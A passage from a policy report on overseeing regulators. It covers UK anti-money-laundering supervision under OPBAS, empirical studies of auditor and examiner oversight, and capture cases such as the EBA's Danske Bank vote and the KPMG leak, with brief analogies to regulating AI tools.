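OPBAS deserves some credit for changing a test that made its own work look good. A year later, the Legal Services Board made the opposite change when it began to grade regulators on how much assurance they had given it.

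Progress on the harder test was slow. In its 2024 report, OPBAS found no material improvement in the core areas, including supervision and enforcement, according to Plenitude Consulting's *More consistent and effective AML supervision required, OPBAS review states* (2024). By the 2026 report, the bodies were more effective than at any time since 2018, according to the FCA's *OPBAS identifies areas where anti-money laundering supervisors can improve*. OPBAS gave the six bodies 48 grades in total: four "effective", 30 "largely effective", 13 "partially effective" and one "ineffective". In both supervision and enforcement, three of the six were only partially effective.

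These were different bodies from those in the 2022/23 round, and two were among the larger ones, which tend to do better. OPBAS was also grading the results of its own efforts. The improvement is probably real, but six bodies are too few to show how large it is.

### Fines and second chances

The 22 bodies issued 60 fines in 2016–17 and 311 in 2020–21. HM Treasury took this increase as a sign that OPBAS had made them more proactive. But the number had already reached 135 in 2017–18, when OPBAS existed for only the last few months of the year. Stricter money-laundering regulations had come into force in June 2017, and the international evaluation was approaching. OPBAS may well have kept the number rising, but it can't have caused most of the rise to 135.

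By 2023–24 the total had fallen back to 240. OPBAS gives the figures for each profession:

| 2023–24 | Accountancy bodies | Legal bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Firms and practitioners supervised | 33,830 | 7,564 |
| Desk reviews and visits | 3,295 | 925 |
| Fines | 201 | 39 |
| Average fine | £1,892 | £12,073 |
| Memberships cancelled | 48 | 1 |

The bodies reviewed about a tenth of their members that year, which OPBAS considers a good rate compared with other anti-money-laundering supervisors. Their response to the breaches they found was less impressive. The average fine of £1,892 would not deter a firm that earns much more than that from a dubious client, and some bodies struggled to collect their fines. Legal bodies fined more heavily but almost never expelled anyone, and OPBAS saw no clear evidence that lawyers complied better than accountants.

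OPBAS blames a habit it calls "assisted compliance". A body finds a breach, helps the firm to correct it, and takes no further action. In extreme cases, a body gave a firm with no risk assessment a template to fill in. Such help might be the right response for a sole practitioner who misunderstood the rules. But OPBAS also found that some supervisors gave firms repeated chances, or far too long, before considering a penalty. It suspects that some bodies are reluctant to penalise firms because they are also membership organisations.

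Spotlight on Corruption made the same complaint about OPBAS in 2021, asking whether it was relying on engagement when it should punish. By mid-2022 OPBAS had given directions to five bodies and had never censured any. The Treasury said the bodies had responded well enough to make censure unnecessary. That is hard to reconcile with OPBAS's finding, a year earlier, that only 26 per cent of bodies used their enforcement tools effectively. OPBAS issued its first public censure in 2025, against the Institute of Certified Bookkeepers.

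### The choice among four models

The Treasury consulted on four ways to reform the system in summer 2023 and published its decision more than two years later, in the UK Government's *Reform of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Supervision Regime* (2025).

| Model | Who would supervise lawyers and accountants | Who mostly favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| "OPBAS+" | The same 22 bodies, under an OPBAS with more powers | The legal and accountancy sectors |
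| Consolidation | A few of the 22 bodies | Few respondents |
| Single professional services supervisor | One public body | Finance, the public sector and civil society |
| Single anti-money-laundering supervisor | One public body, which would also cover banks and casinos | Few respondents |

Of the 95 responses, about 25 per cent came from accountancy, 20 per cent from the legal sector and 15 per cent from financial firms and their trade bodies. The rest came from other regulated businesses, public bodies, think tanks and academics. The professions wanted to keep supervising themselves, while banks, which already have a public supervisor, thought lawyers should have one too. Because respondents' preferences depended largely on their sector, the number favouring each model is little guide to which was best.

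Under OPBAS+, the overseer could have gained the power to write binding rules for the bodies and to fine them. Supporters pointed out that this was the cheapest and quickest option and would build on five years of improvement. Critics replied that the weakest bodies were unlikely to improve much whatever OPBAS did.

The government chose the third model and gave the work to the FCA. It had several reasons:

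- One supervisor can compare risks across all the firms and concentrate on the worst, instead of 23 supervisors each ranking its own.
- Public supervisors have a stronger record of penalties that deter.
- Police and other agencies would share intelligence more readily with a public body. Law enforcement reported that it still received few referrals from the professional bodies.
- Every other sector under the money-laundering regulations already has a public supervisor.

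About 60,000 firms will change supervisor. According to RUSI, 34,000 accountancy firms and 7,500 law firms will move from the professional bodies, and 18,000 accountancy firms and formation agents will move from HMRC. OPBAS had no authority over HMRC, so nearly a third of these firms were outside the two-tier system from the start. Some accountants had suggested extending OPBAS's remit to HMRC. Without that change, OPBAS+ would not have improved supervision of the firms under HMRC.

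### What the professions say they will lose

The most common objection is that a general supervisor will not understand the firms it inspects. Lawyers have a duty to keep clients' communications confidential, known as legal privilege, and an inspector has to know when it applies and when a firm is misusing it to withhold information. The supervisor would also have to understand the separate legal systems of Scotland and Northern Ireland. The government says the FCA will build up this expertise, but experienced staff are scarce, and those at the professional bodies may not want to move.

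Another worry is that firms will have two regulators. The Solicitors Regulation Authority will still oversee solicitors' professional conduct while the FCA oversees their anti-money-laundering compliance, and the same facts may matter to both. The Solicitors Regulation Authority failed to act on PM Law partly because it had not combined what its own departments knew. Sharing information between two organisations is usually harder than sharing it within one.

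The Law Society of Scotland has identified a more specific gap, reported in Scottish Legal News' *Law Society*. The FCA could stop a firm from doing property work while the firm still held a buyer's money. The Society can currently step in and complete the purchase, but it believes neither body would have that power under the government's proposals. This seems a fair criticism, and one Parliament could fix without abandoning the reform.

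Nobody knows what the change will cost. The 22 professional bodies spend about £15 million a year on this supervision, or roughly £360 for each firm or practitioner, and employ the equivalent of 213 full-time staff. The government has not published a comparable figure for the FCA. *FCA to start taking on AML oversight from 2028* (Rose, 2026) reported that Lord Vaux, an independent peer, called the official impact assessment "almost laughably poor" because it did not properly consider the cost of having two supervisors. The Treasury minister, Lord Pitt-Watson, said he was not aware of any such calculation but did not expect costs to be materially higher. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, said the FCA seemed to want the professional bodies to keep providing guidance and training unpaid.

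The professions do not all agree on the reform. The Association of Accounting Technicians, one of the 22 bodies, welcomed the Treasury's later response on it (Umesh, 2026, *AAT welcomes Treasury's response on UK AML supervision reform*).

### Removal without a replacement

When the government created OPBAS, it assumed some bodies might leave the system or lose their role. The same 22 bodies were still on the list in March 2026, some under new names.

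OPBAS's most serious threat was to have a professional body removed as a supervisor, but Helena Wood had asked where that body's members would go. Accountants had a fallback, because HMRC supervises any accountant who belongs to no professional body. Lawyers had no fallback, and many respondents to the consultation wanted the government to name one. Numbers also mattered, because another body could easily have taken on 17 legal executives, but it is hard to see who could have taken on almost 11,000 accountancy firms at short notice.

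A substitute supervisor does not seem to be enough by itself to ensure strong enforcement. HMRC could have taken over from the accountancy bodies, yet OPBAS has generally graded them lower on enforcement than the legal bodies. Perhaps the accountancy bodies did not expect to be replaced, because OPBAS never recommended removing any supervisor.

Most sectoral regulators of AI would be in the lawyers' position. If a health regulator kept approving unsafe triage tools, no second health regulator could take over its hospitals. An overseer would therefore need sanctions that leave the regulator in place, such as issuing binding directions, replacing its leaders or overturning particular decisions.

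### Too many supervisors

OPBAS also could not change the number of bodies it oversaw. Even if it had brought all 22 up to the same standard, each would have had its own view of risk, its own fees and its own relationship with the police. In 2025 supervisors uploaded warnings to a shared intelligence database in numbers ranging from one to 255, with wide differences between supervisors of similar size. Those warnings help stop people rejected by one body from joining another. The smallest bodies could hardly afford specialist investigators, however good OPBAS's advice was.

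Common rules under OPBAS+ would have reduced some of these differences, but they would not have let anyone compare a risky law firm with a risky accountancy firm and send an inspector to the riskier one.

Merging the supervisors would have dealt with fragmentation but made it even harder to remove one. Some respondents pointed out that if only two or three supervisors remained and one failed, OPBAS would have almost nowhere to transfer the failed one's members. Having a few large supervisors instead of many small ones makes consistency easier to achieve, but the overseer can then hardly make a credible threat to remove one. Direct supervision avoids this trade-off by removing the lower tier, but it leaves the country dependent on the FCA, which would also be hard to replace quickly.

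### Did OPBAS succeed?

A good deal of evidence supports the view that the overseer did its job and the tier below it was badly designed. The bodies improved in every area between the first two reports. In 2021 a third of them had still not effectively separated their regulatory work from their work for members, but all six in the latest round had. OPBAS did not create, and could not abolish, most of the remaining weaknesses, such as the bodies' dependence on members and the limited resources of the small ones. Rose reported Baroness Kramer's view that OPBAS was already dealing with fragmentation "reasonably effectively" and that the reform was disproportionate.

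But this reading understates OPBAS's own failings. Weak enforcement appeared in its first report and remained a problem in 2026. OPBAS took three years to test whether supervision worked and seven to censure anybody. A bolder overseer might have named the bodies that failed to separate their roles, or asked the Treasury to remove a very small one as a warning to the rest. OPBAS did neither, so its record cannot show whether the lower tier was beyond repair or had never faced much pressure, which OPBAS+ would have tested.

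The record also doesn't show that direct supervision works better. Some respondents doubted whether HMRC, a public supervisor, had given this work enough priority. RUSI's *Unfinished Business* notes that the Financial Action Task Force has not yet given any country its top grade for supervising lawyers, accountants and similar businesses in its current round of evaluations. Singapore has the second-highest grade, and most of the others are only "moderate". The EU, meanwhile, is adding an authority above its national supervisors.

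Still, OPBAS was useful, because ministers drew much of their evidence for replacing the system from its reports. If OPBAS had not switched to testing effectiveness, the government might have gone on believing that 86 per cent of the bodies had a sound approach to risk.

### The bill and the years until 2030

The reform needs an Act of Parliament. The Financial Services and Markets Bill passed the Lords in September 2026, and MPs gave it a second reading on 10 November. Its Commons committee stage was due to begin on 24 November, and UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) showed it still in the Commons on 27 November. RUSI expects the bill to pass and thinks it should.

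The government expects the first firms to move to FCA supervision before the end of 2028 and all of them by mid-2030, provided that the FCA has working systems, trained staff, arrangements for sharing information and clear guidance for firms. Until then, the professional bodies must keep supervising firms they will lose. Their staff may leave for more secure jobs, and the bodies have little reason to start a difficult investigation that the FCA will inherit. OPBAS will have to keep them working, although the threat of removal is now a weak incentive.

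## What happens in measured trials when inspectors are themselves inspected?

Britain's professional bodies supervised their members better after OPBAS began overseeing them, but stricter laws and an international evaluation were also pushing them to improve. Measuring an overseer's effect requires comparing inspectors who have one with similar inspectors who don't. Researchers have made this comparison, or something close to it, for pollution auditors in India, bank examiners in the United States and the accounting firms that audit listed companies.

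### A randomised trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

The formal rules included good safeguards. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $500) for an audit that usually cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

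*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of a different arrangement, run with the regulator at 473 factories, most of them textile plants. The researchers picked 233 at random for a package of four reforms, which ran through 2009 and 2010. The other 240 carried on as before.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
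2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

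Near the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked some of the ordinary factories without warning the auditors, so they could measure false reporting in both groups.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

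The package therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories audited under the package than at the others. They evidently knew how to measure it, so their false reports came more from bad incentives than from a lack of skill.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at the reformed factories. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group, and the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

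The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The regulator seldom took severe action against a factory slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Factories seem to have changed their behaviour in response to honest reports only when they expected the regulator to act on them.

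Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, though they describe these figures as far from definitive.

### Which reform made the difference?

The trial cannot separate the effects of the individual reforms, because every reformed factory got the whole package. The researchers expected the reforms to depend on one another. If a factory can still choose its auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when somebody occasionally repeats their measurements. Assigning auditors at random also does little good if the fee is too low to pay for laboratory tests.

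Two pieces of evidence bear on individual parts of the reform, but neither comes from random assignment. Reported pollution at the reformed factories was falling until accuracy pay began, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It did not jump at the ordinary factories, so the bonus probably made auditors more honest, unless something else changed at the same time. When back-checks later reached the ordinary factories, auditors whose clients had just received one began to report more accurately there. Duflo and colleagues treat this second result as tentative.

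Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. An audit firm with clients in both groups had the extra income whichever factory it was visiting.

California could not expect an 80 per cent improvement from adding back-checks to SB 813, because AI developers would still choose and pay their own IVOs. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to make deals with the back-checkers.

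### Two examiners for the same bank

Public regulators don't compete for clients the way Gujarat's auditors do, so they may have less reason to be lenient. American banking offers a way to check this, because a state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Under a 1994 law, the examiners had begun to take turns at the same bank, every 12 months or every 18 for smaller banks. Comparing banks that have different supervisors would be misleading, since a weak bank may seek out a lenient supervisor.

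Suppose state examiners visit a bank in odd years and federal examiners in even years. The bank's health will vary, but there is no reason for it to be worse in even years. If its ratings regularly drop in even years and recover in odd ones, the difference must come from the examiners. If the bank prepared more carefully for the stricter examiner, the ratings would understate the difference in strictness.

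Both sets of examiners use the CAMELS scale, which runs from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble) and covers matters such as capital, loan quality and management.

| Rating changes | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners issued about 1.6 times as many downgrades as state examiners, and more than twice as many severe ones. State examiners reversed some of these downgrades on their next visit. The gap was widest in the score for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits while a federal agency was in charge, though these effects were small.

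A stricter rating isn't necessarily more accurate, but banks with a wide gap between their federal and state ratings were more likely to get into severe trouble later, and states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. The rotation doesn't rule out other explanations for these patterns, since a depressed local economy could produce both lenient examiners and failing banks. Still, the patterns suggest that state examiners were too lenient, rather than that federal examiners were merely too harsh.

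Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment had the largest effect on this leniency, which suggests that state regulators were trying to protect the local economy. Shortages of money and trained staff also contributed. The study found no evidence that examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at banks, so an overseer that looked only for corruption would have missed the problem.

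State examiners were lenient even though they knew that a federal examiner would inspect the same bank next time. In Gujarat, an auditor whose readings disagreed with a back-check could lose money or future work. A state examiner probably had much less to lose. Federal agencies could refuse to accept a state department's examinations, but they based that decision on the department's budget, accreditation and type of reports. A repeat inspection may do little to change the first inspector's behaviour if nobody follows up differences between the two inspections.

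Repeat inspections can still protect the public by catching what the first inspector let through. Agarwal and colleagues found that bank supervision became more lenient once two supervisors took turns instead of both overseeing banks in every cycle.

The results come from fairly healthy banks, because only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination qualified for the rotation. The rotation also excluded the largest banks.

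### Inspecting the firms that audit companies

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the accounting firms that audit listed companies. Until then, accounting firms had reviewed one another. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose individual audits and check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board.

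Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, asked whether investors trusted company accounts more once these inspections began. They measured how far a company's share price moved when its profits differed from forecasts. If investors trust the accounts more, a surprise that used to raise the price by 1 per cent should raise it by more.

The board first inspected the largest American audit firms, in 2003 and 2004. Gipper and colleagues compared these firms' clients with foreign companies that were also listed in the United States but whose auditors the board had not yet inspected. The response to the clients' earnings news grew by almost 20 per cent relative to the foreign companies, so the 1 per cent rise in the example would become nearly 1.2 per cent.

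Foreign companies are an imperfect comparison, and the law that created the board also changed other rules for American companies. The researchers therefore looked separately at small American accounting firms, which the board first inspected at different times over three years. Investors' responses again became stronger after the inspections. This is better evidence that the board was responsible, because the other rule changes mostly took effect on different dates from the inspections.

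But the study measures investors' confidence, which could be misplaced, and it compares the board with peer review rather than with no oversight. It also can't separate the effect of the inspections from the effect of the board's new standards and penalties. Two of the three researchers had worked with the board, Gipper as a research fellow and Leuz as an adviser.

Some foreign governments, including China's until 2022, refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Governments did not decide at random whether to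 admit inspectors, so other differences between countries may explain part of the gap.

Inspections may improve audits that the inspectors have no right to see. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. Audits of these companies improved after the PCAOB first inspected the auditor. The most likely reason is that audit firms changed their general methods. If so, an overseer can influence many more cases than it examines.

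The benefit also seems to depend on what other checks exist. *Audit Regulation and Cost of Equity Capital* reports that foreign companies could raise money more cheaply if their governments allowed the board's inspections, but that the advantage was smaller for companies that were already well governed.

### Has the audit board become more lenient?

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

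In 2026 the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board also proposed to drop a rule that the largest firms must hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was preparing to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*), and in October it was still setting its agenda for new audit standards (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

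That same August, the board published much better results for the four largest accounting firms. Its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 per cent to 5 per cent in two years.

Chance is a very unlikely explanation, since the board examined about 64 audits at each firm. The firms may have improved, as they had in earlier years, but on CLS Blue Sky Blog's calculation the earlier trend would have lowered the rate only to between 14 and 17 per cent. Alternatively, the board or the SEC may have removed findings after the firms objected. Their discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell. Someone independent of both could learn a good deal by re-inspecting a random sample of the audits that the board passed.

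### How many decisions should an overseer re-check?

Suppose 4 per cent of the firms a regulator passed should have failed. If the overseer picks one passed firm at random, it has a 96 per cent chance of having deserved to pass. The chance that ten randomly picked firms all deserved to pass is 0.96 to the power of ten, or 66 per cent, so re-checking ten firms has a 34 per cent chance of finding at least one error. With 50 firms, the chance rises to 87 per cent.

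| Share of firms wrongly passed | Chance of finding an error in 10 re-checks | In 50 | In 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 4% | 34% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 8% | 57% | 98% | Over 99% |

The total number of firms hardly matters unless the sample covers a large share of them. Fifty re-checks are nearly as informative about a regulator with 10,000 firms as about one with 1,000.

These figures hold only if re-checks detect every error. If they detect only half, 50 re-checks have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one error at the 4 per cent error rate. A sample with no detected errors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even if the regulator had wrongly passed 6 per cent of firms, 50 re-checks that detect every error would find none about one time in 20.

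Measuring a regulator's error rate takes far more re-checks than finding an error. If 50 re-checks turn up two mistakes, the best estimate is 4 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5 and 14 per cent. To distinguish reliably between a regulator that wrongly passes 4 per cent of firms and one that wrongly passes 8 per cent, an overseer would need roughly 550 re-checks of each, more than five times the yearly number of Medicare's hospital validation surveys. At £2,000 per re-check, the price in the earlier example, 50 would cost £100,000 and 550 would cost £1.1 million. An overseer with a modest budget could find that a regulator makes mistakes, but it should be wary of publishing a ranking of regulators by error rate.

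An overseer can improve its chances of finding a wrongly passed firm by choosing risky cases. If inspectors had wrongly passed 12 per cent of the firms in a high-risk group, re-checking ten firms from that group would give a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the overseer would learn little about the other firms, and the 42 risky files from the nursing regulator had the same problem. An overseer could choose part of its sample from risky cases and the rest at random.

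Back-checking a small sample of visits can also deter an inspector who cheats often. If each visit has a 20 per cent chance of being back-checked, an inspector who invents readings on ten visits has an 89 per cent chance of being checked on at least one of them. This works only if inspectors can't find out in advance which visits will be checked. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG once obtained confidential inspection plans from its regulator, the PCAOB.

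### What remains untested

No researcher has randomly assigned some regulators, and not others, to be overseen by a second regulator. In Gujarat, back-checkers examined private auditors, but nobody checked the Pollution Control Board, whose choice of penalties largely determined which factories cleaned up. The PCAOB also inspects private firms. The state bank examiners were public regulators, but the federal agencies' role was to examine the same banks, not to evaluate the state examiners.

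The Gujarat results are therefore more relevant to California's IVOs than to a public health regulator. A government can assign auditors to companies and pay them for accuracy, but a hospital usually has only one health regulator, whose inspectors earn a salary. Such a regulator might respond less to back-checks because its staff have less to lose, or it might have less to correct because it doesn't depend on the hospital for its next contract.

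Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers also measured the same pollutants with the same methods. There is no agreed method for testing AI for bias, so an overseer would have to settle on one before it could pay or punish anyone based on the results.

A government could still run a useful trial by randomising inspectors within a single regulator. Britain has only ten health and social care regulators, too few for a randomised comparison between them. An overseer could tell a random half of one regulator's inspectors that somebody would repeat a fifth of their tests, then quietly re-test a sample from both halves. It would have to keep the two groups apart, perhaps in different regions, because inspectors in the other half might also become more careful if they heard about the re-tests, as Gujarat's auditors apparently did.

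## Does a second tier prevent capture or relocate it?

A back-check is of little use if the people who receive the result don't want to act on it. In April 2019 the board of the European Banking Authority (EBA), which oversees Europe's national bank supervisors, rejected a draft finding that two of them had broken EU law. The board's voting members were the heads of the national supervisors, including those of the two accused.

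An overseer meant to stop firms from capturing regulators may end up serving the regulators, the firms or the government of the day. This could happen in at least five ways, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Route | Closest documented case | Effect on the overseer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Overseen regulators sit on its board | The EBA's vote on Danske Bank, 2019 | The board rejected the draft finding |
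| The bodies it checks pay for it | Washington Mutual's fees to its regulator, one tier down | Probably some, alongside other causes |
| Its staff move to the bodies it checks | The leak of inspection plans to KPMG, 2015–17 | KPMG altered files that inspectors were due to read |
| It relies on their information | The Legal Services Board's ratings of the Solicitors Regulation Authority | Ratings that were too high, with no sign of capture |
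| A government puts pressure on it | Changes at the American audit board since 2025 | Unknown |

### The Danske Bank vote

Danske, Denmark's largest bank, admitted in 2018 that about €200 billion of suspicious transactions had flowed through its Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015. The Danish and Estonian regulators publicly blamed each other, as Gronholt-Pedersen (2019) reported for Reuters. The case then went through four stages:

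1. In September 2018 the European Commission asked the EBA to investigate whether either regulator had broken EU law.
2. The EBA opened a formal investigation in February 2019. It convened a panel of its chair and six board members from countries that were not involved.
3. EBA staff did the analysis, and the panel proposed a draft finding of several breaches in how the two regulators had supervised the bank from 2007 to 2014.
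4. The full board voted on the draft on 16 April 2019.

Only France voted for the draft. Thirteen countries, including Denmark and Estonia, voted against it, and the other 14 abstained or were absent, according to MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021). Six board members had sat on the panel that proposed the draft, but at most one of them can have voted for it.

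In a letter to the Commission, *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019), the EBA's interim chair explained the board's reasons. Some members accepted with hindsight that both regulators' supervision had failed, but did not think the failings broke EU law. They also questioned applying the procedure to years when older money-laundering directives were in force. Many thought the duties in those directives were not "clear and unconditional" enough to support a finding of a breach.

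This legal argument had some basis. A directive tells countries what to achieve and leaves them to write the detailed rules, so it can be hard to say exactly which EU duty a lax supervisor has broken. But the board did not regard such findings as impossible, since it had found in July 2018 that a Maltese authority broke EU law over Pilatus Bank.

The European Court of Auditors, which examines how EU bodies perform, concluded in 2021 that there had been undue influence over the Danske investigation. It found "written evidence of attempts to lobby panel members" while they were deliberating. The EBA's rules did not cover whether panel members could accept such approaches or whether their colleagues could make them. The auditors thought national supervisors were too dominant in the EBA's decisions.

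The EBA also declined to investigate two other requests from the Commission about money laundering, partly because the Danske decision left little prospect of success. It took 13 months to reply to one and 26 months to the other.

The Danish FSA (2019), the regulator concerned, correctly argued that neither its own vote nor Estonia's had been decisive, since the draft would have lost by 11 votes to one without them. Its director general, Jesper Berg, later told MLex that such a large majority showed there had been no breach. But the majority could also have been large because supervisors were protecting one another, knowing that each of them might be accused one day. The lobbying makes a purely legal explanation less convincing, though it doesn't prove that anybody changed a vote.

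### What the EBA reformed

Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commission vice-president responsible for financial regulation, called for the EBA to change how it decided such cases, according to City A.M.'s *EU needs to overhaul money laundering safeguards, top official says*. Pervenche Berès, who was leading the European Parliament's work on reforming the EBA, said the supervisors wanted to bury the scandal and that she had proposed an executive board with independent members, according to social-ecologie.eu's *Danske Bank the scandal proves the urgent need of independent authorities*.

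The reform that took effect in January 2020 was narrower. A board member with a conflict of interest must now stay out of both the discussion and the vote. The EBA's new policy applies this rule to members from the accused authority and from any other authority in the same country.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Banking Authority's refusal to grant public access*, issued in February 2022, concluded that the Danish and Estonian members should not have voted. The EBA replied that, according to earlier advice from the Commission, the law did not allow it to exclude any member. The ombudsman nevertheless closed the inquiry because new rules should prevent a repeat.

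The new rules would prevent two supervisors from voting on themselves, but they would not have changed the result in 2019. The other 11 who voted against had no conflict under those rules, although they shared an interest in keeping the procedure weak.

The EBA had also refused to publish the votes, arguing that publicity would expose members to outside pressure, including the expectation that they follow national interests. The ombudsman answered that secrecy makes undue pressure more likely, because outsiders cannot see who gave in to it. The EBA released the record in October 2021, two and a half years after the vote. Outsiders learned how the overseer had worked only because a member of the public asked for the record and two other EU bodies looked into the case.

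### Wirecard, a year later

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Germany had a two-tier system for checking company accounts. A private panel, FREP, examined them first, and the public regulator, BaFin, could step in if FREP's work was inadequate. In February 2019, BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard, but FREP had not finished when the company failed 16 months later.

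The Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to review the case on 25 June 2020. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), published on 3 November, found deficiencies in both bodies' monitoring of the market, in FREP's examinations, and in independence from companies and government. According to ICAEW's *ESMA identifies German supervisory failings in Wirecard case*, BaFin had reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting. Both bodies had enough skilled staff, so understaffing does not explain the failures.

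National supervisors helped ESMA staff write this review too, so their involvement doesn't guarantee a whitewash. The most important difference between the two cases was probably the consequences of the finding. ESMA reported deficiencies in how Germany applied a set of guidelines, which carried no legal penalty. The EBA's board had to decide whether two of its members had broken the law, and a finding that they had would have set a precedent for the other members.

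BETTER FINANCE (2020), which represents investors, regretted that ESMA's review did not cover how BaFin handled the *Financial Times*'s detailed reports about Wirecard in early 2019. BaFin had responded by filing a criminal complaint against the paper's journalists. EU Reporter noted that strict confidentiality rules may also have kept BaFin and FREP from sharing what they knew.

The European overseers uncovered neither scandal, and both acted at the Commission's request after the damage was public. The Court of Auditors found that the EBA had never opened a money-laundering investigation on its own initiative. Germany responded to Wirecard by removing a tier, and since 2022 BaFin has examined company accounts itself.

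### When the overseen learn what will be checked

The American audit board, the PCAOB, faced a more direct attack. In 2013 its inspectors found deficiencies in nearly half of the KPMG audits they examined. KPMG badly wanted better results and recruited Brian Sweet, a PCAOB supervisor. According to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), Sweet downloaded confidential material before he left and told his new bosses which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

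The SEC alleged that a PCAOB inspector, Cynthia Holder, kept supplying him with information until she joined KPMG as well. Another PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, then allegedly passed inspection plans to Holder while he was looking for a job at the firm. Economic models of collusion include a future job among the favours that can secure an inspector's silence, but here the prospect of a job seems to have secured the inspection plans.

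KPMG staff used the lists to review and revise audit papers for at least seven banks after the audits were complete. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, as the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) records. Its auditors had also cheated in training exams, some of which the SEC had ordered after earlier audit failures. Some auditors lowered the pass mark by editing a number in a web link and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct.

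The scheme ran from 2015 until February 2017 and came to light from inside KPMG. According to legal commentary on JD Supra, a senior partner who had twice learned of the leak did nothing until colleagues told him they would report it if he did not.

A ban on moving to an inspected firm would have removed much of the motive but would also make inspectors harder to recruit. An overseer can protect its sample more easily by drawing it late, telling few people, and copying the files before anyone knows which ones it will read. If a health regulator had to submit its test report to the overseer on the day it approved an AI triage tool, the regulator could not quietly improve the report later.

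### Money, information and ministers

The bodies that OPBAS oversees pay for it through a levy, and lawyers pay for the Legal Services Board in much the same way. This kind of funding looks like an obvious route to capture. The best-documented case is one tier down, at the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks directly and was funded by their fees. Before the financial crisis, these banks could choose their regulator to some extent. Washington Mutual supplied at least a tenth of the office's income. The office's examiners recorded hundreds of serious problems at the bank but took little formal action before it failed in 2008.

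The threat in that case was that a bank would leave and take its fees with it. A professional body cannot choose a different overseer, so paying a compulsory levy gives it much less leverage. It can still lobby for the overseer to have a smaller budget or a narrower remit, as the Law Society has done.

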